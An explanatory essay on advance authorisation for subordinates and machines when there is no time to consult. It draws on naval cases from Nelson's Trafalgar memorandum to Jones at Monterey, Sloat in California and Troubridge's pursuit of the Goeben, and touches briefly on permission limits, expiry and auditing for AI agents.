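# Acting Without Asking: Advance Authority for Subordinates and Machines When There Is No Time to Consult

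## What does it mean to authorise an action in advance?

An advance authorisation is permission, given before the event, to act without asking if stated conditions hold. People use it when a decision may be needed before the person entitled to make it has heard of the problem or had time to think. A navy may let a distant captain begin hostilities. A government may let officers use nuclear weapons if nobody can reach the president, an arrangement known as predelegation. A warship's crew may set a gun to fire automatically at incoming missiles.

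The superior is the person with the right to decide. The subordinate is the person or machine that acts in the superior's place. Calling a gun or a program a subordinate stretches the word, since a machine holds no office and is accountable to nobody. But the superior's role is much the same in both cases. The superior decides beforehand what should happen and under which conditions, and then does not intervene. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, calls this moving the human decision upstream.

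### The time comparison

The window is the time during which an action would still achieve its purpose. Consultation time is the time needed to report, get a decision and receive the order. If consultation time is longer than the window, the subordinate cannot consult in time.

Suppose a commodore, a naval officer in charge of a small squadron, is three months' sail from the capital. The governor of a harbour town offers to hand over its fort, but the offer will be worthless once a rival fleet arrives in two weeks. Even if the minister at home needed only an afternoon to decide, the commodore would wait six months for a letter to reach the capital and the answer to return.

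Now suppose a missile is one minute away from a warship. The captain is on board, a few steps from the radar screen, so messages don't have far to travel. But the captain needs several minutes to confirm that the contact is a missile and not a friendly aircraft, check what else is in the line of fire, and give the order.

The commodore is too far away to consult superiors, whereas the captain has too little time, so the remedies differ. A telegraph cable would solve the commodore's problem. No radio would help the captain, who needs either earlier warning or a decision made before the missile appeared. The commodore also has two weeks to make inquiries and consider the offer, while the captain has only a minute to act and must have done all the thinking before it starts.

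Broken communication is like the commodore's case but in one way worse, because an officer can't even estimate how long consultation would take while an enemy is jamming the radio. *Distributed Judgment* (2026), from the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, assumes that rivals of the United States will attack communications and decision-making directly. It recommends sharing information across the whole force while leaving more decisions to subordinate commanders.

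Ghanem turns the comparison into a ratio, the decision window divided by the time a competent person needs for a review. When the window is shorter than the review time, nobody can approve actions one at a time, and Ghanem leaves two options: let the machine act within limits that a person has set beforehand, or don't automate the action at all. The second option is easy to forget, but a lack of time to ask doesn't establish that anybody should act.

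Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has made the comparison once for the whole nuclear industry. Under *Early initiation of safety systems*, its guidance for inspectors, engineered systems should keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator to start, moderate or disable them. Pressing a button takes far less time than that, so the regulator is presumably allowing for the time people need to work out what has gone wrong.

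### Rule, conditional order, discretion

Advance authorisations come in three forms, which differ in how much judgement the superior leaves to the subordinate.

A fixed rule leaves no room for judgement. It pairs something observable with an action, such as "fire at any object that closes on the ship faster than 250 metres a second". A conditional order also names a condition and a permitted response, but somebody has to judge whether the condition holds, as in "if the rival fleet means to take the harbour, you may occupy the fort first". With discretion guided by a purpose, the superior states an end and some limits, such as "keep the harbour out of rival hands without starting a war", and lets the subordinate choose the action. The commodore could work with any of these, but the gun can use only the fixed rule.

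American military doctrine calls guided discretion "mission command". According to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, this approach "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralizes execution appropriate to the situation". The air force has tried to move its officers towards it and away from conditional orders. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), delegation in recent operations was treated as a set of contracts of the type "if this, then you can do that". The air force would rather have commanders state their intent, specify what subordinates must and must not do, and expect them to use the rest of their authority as they see fit, because contracts cover only what their drafters foresaw and it wants its people to exploit opportunities that nobody predicted.

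The same publication still allows commanders to write "conditions-based authorities", often limited in duration, into their plans. Armed forces therefore combine the forms, sometimes in a single order.

Superiors can't delegate powers they lack, and the discretion they do grant has limits. When the air force issued new guidance on mission command in 2023, Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars* (2023) reported the service's warning that it gave subordinates no power to decide anything outside their commander's legal authority, and no "license to ignore commander's intent".

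Conditional orders and guided discretion both depend on the subordinate reading the order as the superior meant it. According to a footnote in U.S. Air Force doctrine, the service has no mechanism to guard against misreadings of delegated authority. The doctrine's suggested remedies include back-briefs, in which subordinates explain their orders to the person who issued them.

Software agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves, do not fit neatly into this scheme. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) notes that such agents can come up with actions nobody listed beforehand, so it proposes limiting the resources an agent may touch (it may edit proposals, say, but not budgets) instead of trying to list its actions. That is closer to the commodore's discretion than to the gun's rule, although a machine exercises that discretion.

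### What an advance authorisation is not

Advance authorisation is different from succession to office, and FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, separates the two in its rules for federal departments. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* defines succession as the formal passing of a position's powers to the holder of another named position because the first holder has died, resigned or become unable to serve. The successor takes over the office, whereas under an advance authorisation the superior remains in office and in charge but can't be consulted in time.

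A short order from the Federal Highway Administration contains both. FHWA (2009) first gives a line of succession: the deputy, then seventeen further positions in sequence. A separate paragraph allows field officials who cannot reach any higher authority during a national emergency to perform the administrator's functions, each within their assigned area. This applies even if the administrator is alive and at work but cannot be reached. A proposal from NDU Press (2014), the publisher of the US National Defense University, applies the same logic to air units that lose contact with headquarters. They could carry out several days of preplanned orders and, in the worst case, regroup into larger units, without any change to the chain of command.

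A subordinate acts on advance authority when they would have had to ask first if there had been time. A harbour master who assigns berths every morning wouldn't need to ask the minister, because berths are the harbour master's job, so this is ordinary division of labour. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly distinguishes delegation from splitting a task into parts, because delegation also involves assigning authority and responsibility, whether the parties are people or AI systems. The person who grants the authority remains responsible. "Authority can be delegated; responsibility cannot," according to *Delegation of Authority and Management by Objectives*, a FEMA training lesson for emergency managers.

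### Two errors

A subordinate acting alone commits wrongful action by acting when the superior would have held back, and wrongful inaction by holding back when the superior would have acted. Both depend on what the superior would have decided if there had been time to ask, not on how things turned out or whether the subordinate is to blame. If the commodore takes the fort on good grounds, unaware that the minister signed a treaty with the rival power a month earlier, that is wrongful action, even though no one could fault the commodore.

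Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose the ship's gun fires at anything that closes faster than 250 metres a second. Most missiles are faster than that and most aircraft are slower, but the two groups overlap. If the crew raises the threshold to 300, the gun will shoot down fewer aircraft but let through more missiles. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. No threshold eliminates both errors if the gun can measure only speed. A radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft would help, because it distinguishes between contacts with similar speeds. Telling the commodore to be bolder or more careful is like changing the threshold, because it tends to reduce one error and increase the other.

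For human subordinates, the overlap lies mostly in other people's intentions. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide to drafting the directives that set out when militaries may use force, lists signs that an approaching party means to attack: it aims its weapons, takes up an attack profile, closes to firing range, or lights up its target with radar. The handbook adds that no checklist can settle the matter, and it suggests ways to learn more, such as a spoken query, a warning, a warning shot, or a change of course to see whether the other side follows. All of these take time, and a query that takes thirty seconds to answer uses up half of the warship's minute.

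U.S. Air Force doctrine warns that a subordinate with too little authority to act may exceed it rather than do nothing, and that too much authority may bring "chaotic, uncoordinated operations". The doctrine offers no evidence for either claim, but the first is plausible because a commander under attack has a strong reason to disregard orders that permit nothing useful.

### The parts of an advance order

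A complete advance order has six parts: a trigger, the evidence required, the permitted actions, an expiry, a means of recall and a duty to report. Few documents cover all six with equal care.

The trigger is the condition that brings the authorisation into force. It can be an event, such as an attack, or the loss of contact itself. FHWA requires both a national emergency and a failure of communications, and excludes any official who can establish and maintain prompt contact with a designated higher authority. Without that exclusion, a field official with a working telephone could claim the administrator's powers just because an emergency was under way.

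The subordinate also has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. For self-defence, Cole and colleagues require a reasonable belief, based on all the facts known at the time, that an attack is imminent. For weapons that rely on sensors, the age of those facts also matters. *Decision Age* (2026), a paper on military command systems, observes that a track two seconds old can look exactly like one four minutes old on an operator's screen. It suggests that an authorisation to engage should hold only while the data are fresher than a set limit, with their age recorded at the moment of decision so that others can check it later. The paper presents this as a direction for work and leaves the limit to policymakers.

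An order needs a default for actions it doesn't mention. Under the *Sanremo Handbook*, commanders must assume that they have no authority for a measure the rules don't address, except in self-defence. They may tighten the rules for their own forces but not loosen them. Drafters can also reserve a rule for a named commander, who must then activate it, either case by case or for a given period, area or mission. Consultation is still necessary, but it takes less time because the rule is already written and needs only the commander's approval.

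Ghanem would choose a machine's permitted actions mainly by whether someone can undo them quickly enough. For example, a program may block a suspicious network address if the block expires automatically. Any action outside the limits needs approval, and if there is no time to get it, the machine may not act. Ghanem's criteria allow one substitute for reversibility, an independent check that the action is right. The test works well for network addresses but helps least where the stakes are highest, as with firing a missile, which can't be undone and is hard to check independently in under a minute.

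Expiry ends an authorisation at a set time, while recall ends it early if the superior withdraws it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity system for software agents, provides for both: an agent's permission lapses after a fixed interval, and its owner can revoke it sooner if the agent misbehaves. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a permission that expires in ten seconds. Recall requires a working channel to the subordinate, but the superior gave the authorisation because no channel was fast enough. A minister who decides to withdraw the commodore's orders needs three months to do so. The highway administrator may end the field officials' powers "at any time", but an official cut off from Washington won't know they have ended, and once contact returns the powers lapse anyway. Expiry works without a channel, but the authorisation may end before the emergency does.

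The last part of an advance authorisation is the duty to report. FEMA's training document *Delegation of Authority* lists reporting requirements among the things a delegation should include, along with the conditions that must be met before command passes on. For machines, Ghanem proposes that people audit a sample of actions afterwards. Reports let the superior correct the subordinate and rewrite the order, but they naturally cover action better than inaction. An officer who watches a contact for a minute and lets it pass may write nothing down, and the superior will then never learn if that was wrong unless the order also requires subordinates to record when they held back.

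## How were naval commanders instructed when an answer took months?

In a fleet under sail, an admiral could signal his captains with flags, though they might not see them. A captain on a distant station had only the written instructions he sailed with. Navies therefore put what guidance they could in writing before a ship left port, and judged the captain's conduct when he returned.

### Instructions, flags and courts martial

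From 1691 to 1783 Britain's Royal Navy fought under printed instructions that hardly changed. *Fighting Instructions, 1530-1816* (Corbett, 1905) collects the surviving copies. Many articles paired a flag with a manoeuvre. In Sir George Rooke's 1703 set, a red and white flag near the stern and the firing of one gun ordered the fleet into line with certain ships leading, and a Genoese flag in the same place put other ships in the lead. Flagships in between repeated the signal to distant squadrons. Other articles were prohibitions. No ship could leave its station "upon any pretence whatsoever" until its captain had reported its condition to a flag officer and received directions. If a captain failed in his duty, the flag officer could replace him on the spot.

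An admiral could order by flag only what the signal book already contained. When Admiral Mathews fought the French and Spanish off Toulon in 1744, the book had no signal telling ships already in action to move closer to the enemy, as a pamphlet complained during the dispute that followed. Boats could carry such an order, but slowly.

Sealed orders let an admiralty decide a matter in advance without telling the captain too early. He carried them unopened until he reached a stated place or received a signal, which was number 16 in the British signal book of Nelson's day. Other orders gave the captain some discretion. Under American cruising instructions from the War of 1812, quoted by The Captain's Clerk, a captain was to obey his orders unless an unforeseen event made a deviation "indispensable", and then to stay as close as he could to their "Spirit and object".

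Flags could also contradict each other. Olex (2021), in *The Painful Task of Thinking Belongs To Me*, describes the battle off the Chesapeake on 5 September 1781, when Rear Admiral Graves flew two signals at once, one to form a line and one to engage the French. Rear Admiral Hood, commanding the rear, reasoned that he couldn't obey both and that the line took priority. His division stayed out of most of the fighting. The fleet then withdrew to New York, leaving General Cornwallis's army at Yorktown without relief.

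Historians disagree about how much the instructions were to blame for failures of this kind. Corbett thought them rigid, and credited Admiral Vernon with beginning to loosen them around 1740 through "Additional Instructions". Olex contrasts this with the argument of John Creswell, a later naval historian, that the instructions were a means of communication and did not bind admirals. Both views have some merit, because admirals had more freedom than captains. An admiral could add articles and signals of his own, as Mathews and Vernon did, but a captain in the line had to keep his place and wait for the admiral's signals.

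A captain who misjudged what his superiors wanted could face a court martial. Every officer knew this before he sailed, so the threat could influence him even where no letter could reach him. Britain had executed Admiral John Byng in 1757 for his conduct in battle, and the example pushed officers towards fighting. According to Dancy and Wilson (2020), in *Sir John Orde and the Trafalgar Campaign*, the navy still expected officers in 1805 to attack whatever the odds or the strategic situation. In April of that year Vice Admiral Orde was blockading Cádiz with five ships of the line, the largest class of warship, when eleven French ones came through the Strait of Gibraltar. Orde withdrew to the English Channel, where he rightly expected Napoleon to concentrate his fleets. The writer of one letter to the head of the Admiralty hoped to see him dismissed, if not shot. Dancy and Wilson defend the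 withdrawal but fault Orde for knowing where the French were and failing to tell Nelson, who might otherwise have stopped the campaign six months before Trafalgar.

### Nelson's memorandum

In a plan of attack from 1803, which Corbett prints in full, Nelson warned his captains that they might misunderstand a signal or wait for one he could not make. He expected officers who knew his object, "a close and decisive battle", to work out for themselves whatever the signals left out.

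His memorandum of 9 October 1805, twelve days before Trafalgar, turned this into a plan. Forming forty ships into a single line would take so long that the enemy might escape a decisive battle, so the fleet would fight in the order in which it sailed, with two lines of sixteen ships and an advance squadron of eight fast ones. Nelson wanted the British to overpower the centre and rear of the enemy's line before the ships at its head could turn back to help. Once the second in command knew these intentions, he would direct his own line. Nelson also gave a default for captains who could not see or perfectly understand the signals, writing that no captain could "do very wrong if he places his ship alongside that of an enemy".

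By the morning of the battle, the plan was familiar enough that Collingwood, the second in command, reportedly wished Nelson would stop signalling, since they all knew what to do. But Corbett found that most of the admirals who imitated the memorandum after Nelson's death had misunderstood its principles, and he called one version from 1807 "confused past all understanding".

Nelson's default favoured action, which suited the circumstances because his captains knew that Britain was at war, and with whom. A captain who attacked the wrong French ship might spoil the plan but would still be fighting the French, whereas one who waited for a clear flag, as Hood had, could keep a whole division out of the battle. The same rule would have been dangerous on a distant station in peacetime, where a commander might first have to find out whether he had an enemy.

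### Jones at Monterey, 1842

Commodore Thomas ap Catesby Jones took over the American Pacific squadron in late 1841. According to Smith, in *The War That Wasn't*, his orders were to protect American commerce, improve the discipline of his men and gather useful information, across a station that ran from the west coast of the Americas to the 180th meridian. Garrett, in *The Commodore's Decision*, quotes a letter of 10 December 1841 in which Abel Upshur, the Secretary of the Navy, allowed Jones to start hostilities only if "prompt and effectual protection to the honor and interests" of the United States made it necessary. He was to be especially careful with a country at peace with the United States. The orders left Jones to judge when force was necessary and named no specific event that would justify it. Jones later complained to Upshur that he had no instructions on the question he thought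 vital, which was what to do if Britain occupied California, then part of Mexico.

Jones reached Callao, in Peru, in May 1842 and heard that a French squadron had left Chile for an unknown destination. On 5 September the British flagship sailed from Callao under sealed orders. Jones hurried to Lima to meet the American chargé d'affaires, and while they were talking a packet arrived from the American consul at Mazatlán, on Mexico's west coast. In a letter dated 22 June, the consul warned that war was close. He enclosed a Mexican newspaper of 4 June, full of angry official correspondence about Texas, and a Boston paper repeating a New Orleans report that Mexico had ceded the Californias to Britain for seven million dollars. In a letter that Bechtel (1948) reprinted in *Commodore Jones' War*, Jones wrote that this evidence had left him in no doubt that there "would be war" immediately, and he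 went on to treat this forecast as news.

The squadron sailed on 7 September. Smith's *Thomas ap Catesby Jones and the First Implementation of the Monroe Doctrine* dates Jones's meeting with his three captains to the next day. Jones called them aboard and showed them the evidence. He first asked whether the rumours of war and of the cession were "sufficiently probable" to justify taking ships away from Peru and Chile and sending them to California. The captains said yes, without doubt. He then asked under what circumstances, if any, it would be proper to occupy California ahead of the British. They answered that if the United States and Mexico were at war, it was their duty to take every port they could hold. They added that President Monroe's policy against European expansion in the Americas would also make it their duty to forestall a European occupation.

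Nobody seems to have asked how strong the evidence of war had to be before anyone landed. A probable rumour was reason enough to sail to California, because the squadron could return with little harm done if the rumour proved false. But the captains had made a landing depend on an actual war or a European occupation. Jones received no fresh news at sea, and by 18 October his newest evidence from Mexico was almost four months old. Yet that day he told his crews that Mexico was "the enemy of our country".

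Jones had thought about what would happen if he was wrong. In a letter to Upshur that Garrett quotes, he reasoned that if there was war, conquest would give the United States a claim to California that a British treaty could not easily displace. If there was no war, he might be blamed, but his government would not be, because it had given no orders. He was prepared to lose his commission, but he badly underestimated the harm to his government.

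Smith lists several signs that suggested the rumour was wrong, and how Jones dealt with them. Jones saw no unfamiliar ships north of the equator, but this apparently did not make him doubt the rumour. Off Monterey on 19 October he stopped a Mexican trading vessel, and neither its captain nor the Mexican officers who came out to the flagship had heard of any quarrel. The mate of a merchant ship said that rumours of war had delayed his ship for a week in Hawaii, but that he had heard nothing new since reaching Monterey except that the British were about to take Upper California. Jones took the report about the British as confirmation, and he thought it a bad sign that no American came out from the town.

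At four that afternoon Jones demanded Monterey's surrender and gave the authorities eighteen hours to reply. When the Mexican commissioners came aboard to negotiate, the American merchant Thomas Larkin came with them as interpreter. Larkin asked which side had declared war, and said there were recent papers on shore that mentioned no conflict. He failed to produce them, so Jones suspected a trick and decided he had to act even faster.

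On the morning of 20 October, a force of 150 sailors and marines took the town, which had 29 regular soldiers, without firing a shot. The next day Jones's secretary found the papers Larkin had mentioned. The latest were from late August, and none mentioned hostilities or a cession. Jones consulted two of his captains, and at four o'clock his men lowered the American flag and raised the Mexican one with full ceremony.

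Jones would have had to wait months for an answer from Washington, but he could have checked the newspapers ashore, a short boat ride away. He had already sent an officer ashore under a flag of truce, and his own ultimatum gave him until the next morning. He seems not to have checked because he thought the British admiral might arrive at any moment. According to Smith, the British were not sailing for California.

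The Mexican government and press were furious. In *Special Message*, Tyler told the House of Representatives on 18 February 1843 that Jones had acted "entirely of his own authority" and that his government had recalled him. The administration apologised to Mexico and suspended talks on buying California. Smith believes the seizure delayed the American acquisition of California by several years but also reduced British and French interest in it. Upshur considered himself partly responsible and gave later commanders more careful instructions about offending other governments.

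Recalling Jones took longer than deciding to do so. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, his replacement, Commodore Dallas, found only the squadron's slowest ship in port when he reached Callao. Jones had left on a long cruise of the Pacific islands, by a route that seemed chosen to avoid Dallas. Dallas set out after him on 12 July 1843, almost nine months after the landing, and later demanded a court martial. A new Secretary of the Navy dropped all charges. Jones received no reprimand and got the Pacific command back during the Mexican War, when offending Mexico was no longer a concern.

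### Sloat's order, 1845 to 1846

The navy next tried a conditional order, as it had in 1801 with Commodore Dale in the Mediterranean. *Alta California* (1847), an anonymous attack on the war with Mexico by "a captain of volunteers", prints the text. On 24 June 1845 George Bancroft, Secretary of the Navy, told Commodore John Sloat of the Pacific squadron to avoid any act that could be construed as aggression. But if Sloat should "ascertain with certainty" that Mexico had declared war on the United States, he was to take San Francisco at once and blockade or occupy whatever other ports he could. Bancroft explained that he was writing because the squadron was far away and hard to communicate with.

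These instructions were much clearer than those Jones had received. Bancroft named the event, the action and the standard of proof, which he expressed in three ways. Sloat had to know "beyond a doubt", "with certainty", and by the certainty of an "express declaration". But Bancroft did not give the order an expiry date or tell Sloat whether to take San Francisco if the two countries began fighting without a Mexican declaration of war.

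They did begin that way, on the Rio Grande in the spring of 1846, and Congress then declared war. On 13 May Bancroft wrote to Sloat that the situation described in the 1845 order had arrived, and told him to carry out the order "with energy and promptitude". Two days later he added that Sloat was to take San Francisco "without fail". Bancroft sent three copies of the first letter by different routes, but Sloat's report of the campaign cites only the 1845 order. While Sloat waited at Mazatlán, he had to work out from other sources whether the order's condition had been met. The dates below come mainly from Rives's *The United States and Mexico*.

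| Date in 1846 | News or event | What Sloat did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Guadalajara newspapers announce a Mexican victory on the Rio Grande and the capture of American cavalry | Sent a sloop to Monterey with a letter saying he meant to follow "immediately", but stayed at Mazatlán |
| 31 May | Word arrives of the battles of Palo Alto and Resaca de la Palma | Wrote to Bancroft that the news justified acting on the order and that he would sail at once, then sent another sloop instead |
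| 5 June | Word arrives that the Americans have captured Matamoros | Wrote to Bancroft, in a letter dated 6 June, that the order did not yet apply |
| 7 June | Word arrives that the American navy is blockading Veracruz | Got under way for Monterey that afternoon, according to his ship's log (his report gives 8 June) |
| 2 July | At Monterey he finds no further war news, but learns that American settlers have risen in the north under a US army officer | Waited five days |
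| 7 July | | Landed about 250 men and raised the American flag |

In the letter of 6 June, Sloat took back what he had written a week earlier. He now thought that even the Mexican attack on American troops would not justify taking any part of California, because "neither party have declared war". He would wait until he was certain that one side had done so, or until he learned that the American squadron in the Gulf of Mexico had begun offensive operations.

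By the definitions used here, Jones committed wrongful action and Sloat wrongful inaction. Upshur had told Jones to be especially careful with a country at peace, and the president disowned the seizure. Bancroft had wanted San Francisco taken since 13 May, but Sloat did not land anyone in California until 7 July. Some of that delay was travel, since the voyage took 25 of the 51 days between the first newspaper reports and the landing at Monterey. Sloat spent the other 26 days waiting, 21 at Mazatlán and five at Monterey.

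Those 26 days seem to have done little harm. The British admiral Seymour had no orders to seize California. He reached Monterey on 16 July, exchanged courtesies with the Americans for a week and left. Rives calls the later American story of a race between Sloat and Seymour for California a legend. In both 1842 and 1846, then, the American commander had more time than he could have known.

The navy nevertheless treated Sloat's error more harshly in one respect. Bryan (2017) explains in *The USS Cyane, Samuel Francis Du Pont, and the War with Mexico* that Sloat handed over command because of his health, under orders that allowed him to go home if he was ill. When he arrived in November, according to Rives, he received a very sharp reprimand for his delay. Jones had lost his command for taking a town from a country at peace, but nobody reprimanded him. An officer comparing the two cases might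 well have concluded that too much zeal was safer for his reputation than too little. The comparison is rough, though, because Upshur had refused to humiliate a commander he thought able and well-intentioned, while Sloat answered to a different secretary in wartime.

### Why did Sloat wait?

Bancroft's wording gave Sloat good grounds for the letter of 6 June. Bancroft had told him to act only once he was certain that Mexico had declared war, and had warned him against aggression. A battle on a disputed border did not meet that condition. Read strictly, neither did the American declaration of war, though Bancroft wrote on 13 May as if it did. A subordinate who read the instruction literally could have kept waiting after his superior considered the matter settled.

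Sloat's own substitute, news of an American blockade, worked better. A blockade is easier to confirm than a state of war, and an American one showed what Washington had decided, which a Mexican newspaper could not. The news came the day after he wrote the letter, and he sailed within a day of hearing it. If Bancroft had listed such signs in 1845, Sloat would have had less to interpret, though he might not have sailed any sooner.

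But the wording doesn't fully explain his delay, because on 31 May Sloat had read the same order as permitting him to act. He also didn't need certainty to move his ships. He could have sailed in May, as he told the consul at Monterey he would, and waited off California for proof. At the speed of his actual voyage, he would have arrived around 12 June. He had a reason to stay at Mazatlán, because war news arrived there sooner than at Monterey, but he could have left a ship behind to bring the news on, as he did when he finally sailed.

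Rives attributes the delay mainly to Sloat's character. He describes Sloat as sick, anxious for someone to relieve him, and moved by a "single-minded desire to avoid responsibility and possible censure". The best evidence for this view is the five days at Monterey, because Sloat had already decided that the blockade justified an attack and finally acted without further news of the war. Rives also points out that Sloat could not bring himself to hand over command until his successor, Robert Stockton, more or less dictated the order to him. But Rives had little respect for Sloat, and he diagnosed the "nervous disease" from old letters. Although Sloat did report that he was in poor health, an order that demanded certainty is enough to explain his three weeks of caution at Mazatlán.

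The memory of Jones may also have held Sloat back, but this explanation has the least direct support of the three. Sloat commanded the same squadron, and four years after Jones's embarrassment he was about to seize the same town. On 6 June he worried that he would be attacking a country with which the United States was not formally at war, which is exactly what Jones had done. The fear of censure that Rives attributes to Sloat would also fit. But a careful reader of Bancroft's order would have had the same worry without having heard of Jones, and Sloat does not mention Jones in his report of 31 July. Smith's account of Upshur's more careful instructions shows that the navy's leadership learned from the affair, but not that it held Sloat back.

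Sloat might also have done more to get better news. In *The Journals of Marine Second Lieutenant Henry Bulls Watson 1845-1848*, Watson, a marine officer serving under Sloat, complained in March 1846 that the squadron could rely on little of what it heard. He thought the commodore had blundered badly by not keeping a ship at Panama to bring regular mail from the United States when everyone expected trouble with Mexico. No ship could have brought Bancroft's letter of 13 May to Mazatlán in four days, but Sloat spent the next three weeks piecing together news of the war from whatever reports happened to reach a Mexican port.

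## What changed when headquarters could send orders at once?

In 1846 a letter from Washington took months to reach the Pacific squadron. By 1914 the Admiralty in London, which ran the Royal Navy, could get an order to an admiral in the Mediterranean in an hour or two, by telegraph and then radio.

Instant communication cut the travelling time out of consultation, but somebody on the spot still had to notice that there was a question to ask, describe the situation and put it into code. The superior then had to decide about a place he couldn't see. The faster link also tempted superiors to send orders about fights that were still going on, or that might begin in a week, while knowing little about either.

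### The "superior force" telegram

At the end of July 1914 Germany had two warships in the Mediterranean, the light cruiser Breslau and the battle cruiser Goeben, which was faster than a battleship but had similar guns. France was about to ship some 40,000 troops from Algeria to the mainland, and the Goeben could have sunk the transports. The British commander, Admiral Sir Berkeley Milne, had three battle cruisers, as well as four older and weaker armoured cruisers under Rear-Admiral Ernest Troubridge.

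On 30 July Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, drafted a telegram to Milne. In the text that Churchill later published, Milne's first task was to protect the French transports by "covering and if possible bringing to action individual fast German ships", particularly the Goeben. Milne was not to be "brought to action against superior forces" unless he was fighting alongside the French in a general battle. Churchill added that Milne's squadrons were fast enough to let him choose his moment.

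Churchill explained afterwards that by superior forces he had meant the Austrian fleet. Austria had three dreadnoughts, the most powerful type of battleship, and Britain didn't want Milne to fight them alone. Miller, in *Superior Force*, prints the draft with its corrections. One sentence already warned Milne not to get into a serious fight with Austrian ships until Italy had shown which side it was on. Churchill then struck out a mention of Austrian ships from the sentence about attacking fast raiders and twice qualified the sentence about superior forces, but he never wrote down which forces he meant. Miller thinks Churchill should have deleted the sentence about superior forces, since Milne already had his warning about the Austrians.

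The telegram is worded differently in the trial record, as quoted in The National Archives' *The court martial of Rear-Admiral Troubridge*. In that version, Milne was to help the French by "preventing" the Goeben from interfering, and was not to be brought into action "with a superior force except in consultation with the French". "A superior force" can easily mean one powerful ship, while "superior forces" is less naturally read that way. The trial version also has no instruction to bring the Goeben to action. Churchill's text is probably closer to what London sent, because it agrees with the draft and with the official history, the Naval Staff's *The Mediterranean 1914-1915* (1923). The trial version may be a paraphrase, since navies often paraphrased coded telegrams to protect the code.

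The order lost more of its context on the way to Troubridge. Milne showed him the telegram on 2 August, and they discussed what counted as a superior force. According to Miller, Troubridge remembered saying that he considered one battle cruiser superior to a whole squadron of cruisers unless the cruisers could get within range of her. He also remembered Milne replying that the situation wouldn't arise because Troubridge would have two battle cruisers with him. Milne remembered only that Troubridge had called such a fight difficult. Troubridge's written orders then included a passage, with no mention of Austria, saying that Milne was to avoid action "against superior force" in the early stages and that Troubridge should be guided by this.

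The next day the Admiralty sent the two battle cruisers west to look for the Goeben. If Troubridge's memory was right, Milne's answer no longer applied, but neither man reopened the question. On 4 August Milne repeated the warning about superior forces, again without saying what they were.

### The night of 6 August

Britain went to war with Germany at midnight on 4 August. The Goeben was soon taking on coal at Messina, in Sicily. Milne kept his battle cruisers to the west to protect the French transports, unaware that the whole French fleet was already guarding them. The two navies had never practised communicating by radio, and one French message came through as "French C.-in-C. befell Algiers all be very strict". Troubridge's four cruisers guarded the entrance to the Adriatic, where the Austrian fleet had its bases.

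The Goeben left Messina by the southern exit about six in the evening on 6 August. The light cruiser Gloucester followed her and reported every change of course by radio, although the Germans were jamming her signals.

London's orders didn't keep up with events. On 4 August the Admiralty told Milne to keep his ships six miles from the coast of neutral Italy, which closed the narrow Strait of Messina to him. On the evening of the 6th it lifted the ban, still not knowing that the Goeben had sailed. The telegram took about two hours to reach Milne, and by then he had committed his ships to the longer route around Sicily.

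Radio also let two superiors direct one ship at the same time. According to the Naval Staff, Milne ordered the light cruiser Dublin to find and sink the Goeben, while Troubridge ordered the same ship to the Zante Channel. The Dublin's captain first turned north for the Goeben. He turned towards Zante when Milne told him to follow Troubridge's orders, then north again eight minutes later, after asking what Troubridge wanted. The Dublin missed the Goeben in the dark.

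Troubridge had first steered north to meet the Goeben at the mouth of the Adriatic. When he heard at about eleven that she had turned away, he thought it was a feint, because he couldn't imagine what she would do in the eastern Mediterranean. Officials in London knew that Turkey was mobilising and that a German military mission was taking charge of its army, but they had not told Milne. Troubridge turned south just after midnight. By then he could not expect to meet her until about six, in full daylight and with 25 miles of visibility.

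Troubridge had decided long before that he could fight the Goeben successfully only at night, in half light or in confined waters. The figures below come from the Naval Staff, except for the ranges, which the gunnery expert Sir Percy Scott gave him in a letter before the trial.

| | Goeben | Troubridge's four cruisers |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest guns | ten 11-inch | twenty-two 9.2-inch |
| Range | over 25,000 yards | 16,000 yards |
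| Speed on paper | 27 knots | about 21 knots, one ship slower |
| Speed that night | reported as 17 knots from 2 a.m. | about 19 knots on average |

At about three in the morning Troubridge resolved to fight anyway. "I know it is wrong", he told his flag captain, Fawcet Wray, but he couldn't let the squadron be disgraced. Half an hour later, in Miller's account, Wray came back and objected that the Goeben would see the cruisers from a great distance and could circle them at more than 16,000 yards, hitting them from beyond the range of their guns. Wray thought it might be "the suicide of the squadron". Troubridge asked whether he could get any closer, and Wray said no. Troubridge then consulted the navigator, and at 3.47 the squadron turned away.

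Troubridge could have consulted his superior, Milne, by radio at any time that night. Instead he dictated a signal at 4.05, after he had turned away, reporting that he had given up the chase. His staff took 44 minutes to encode and send it, and Milne read it at 5.15. Milne sent a reproachful reply asking why he had not gone on to cut off the Goeben, and Troubridge received it at 8.30. If he had asked for instructions when he turned south, an equally slow reply would still have reached him by about three, well before he expected to meet the Goeben at six. He didn't ask because he thought Milne already knew his view, but Milne thought he was going to attack.

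A second error in London then helped the Goeben escape. Milne set out after her on 8 August, but an Admiralty clerk mistakenly sent the telegram announcing war with Austria. Milne's war orders required him to concentrate near Malta if that war began, so he turned back and lost a day. The conditional order and the false report are enough to explain the delay, though Churchill blamed the Fates. The Goeben reached the Dardanelles on 10 August and joined the Turkish navy, and by the end of October Turkey was fighting on Germany's side.

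### Why did the court acquit Troubridge?

Two admirals held an inquiry in September and found against Troubridge. They thought the four cruisers had "a very fair chance of at least delaying" the Goeben by damaging her. Miller reports that they also thought the telegram's remark about speed made its meaning clear. Milne's squadrons were fast enough to choose their moment against Austrian battleships, but the Goeben was faster than any of them. This argument is persuasive about what Churchill meant, but less so about what Troubridge should have understood, because his written orders left out the remark about speed and he had read the full telegram only once, at Malta.

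The court martial sat from 5 to 9 November. According to The National Archives, Troubridge argued that the Goeben was three and a half to seven knots faster than his ships and could hit them from further away. The court accepted that he was right to treat her as a superior force in "the particular circumstances of weather, time, and position" in which they would have met. It also found that his orders to keep a close watch on the Adriatic justified giving up the chase when he did. It acquitted him honourably, but he never commanded at sea again.

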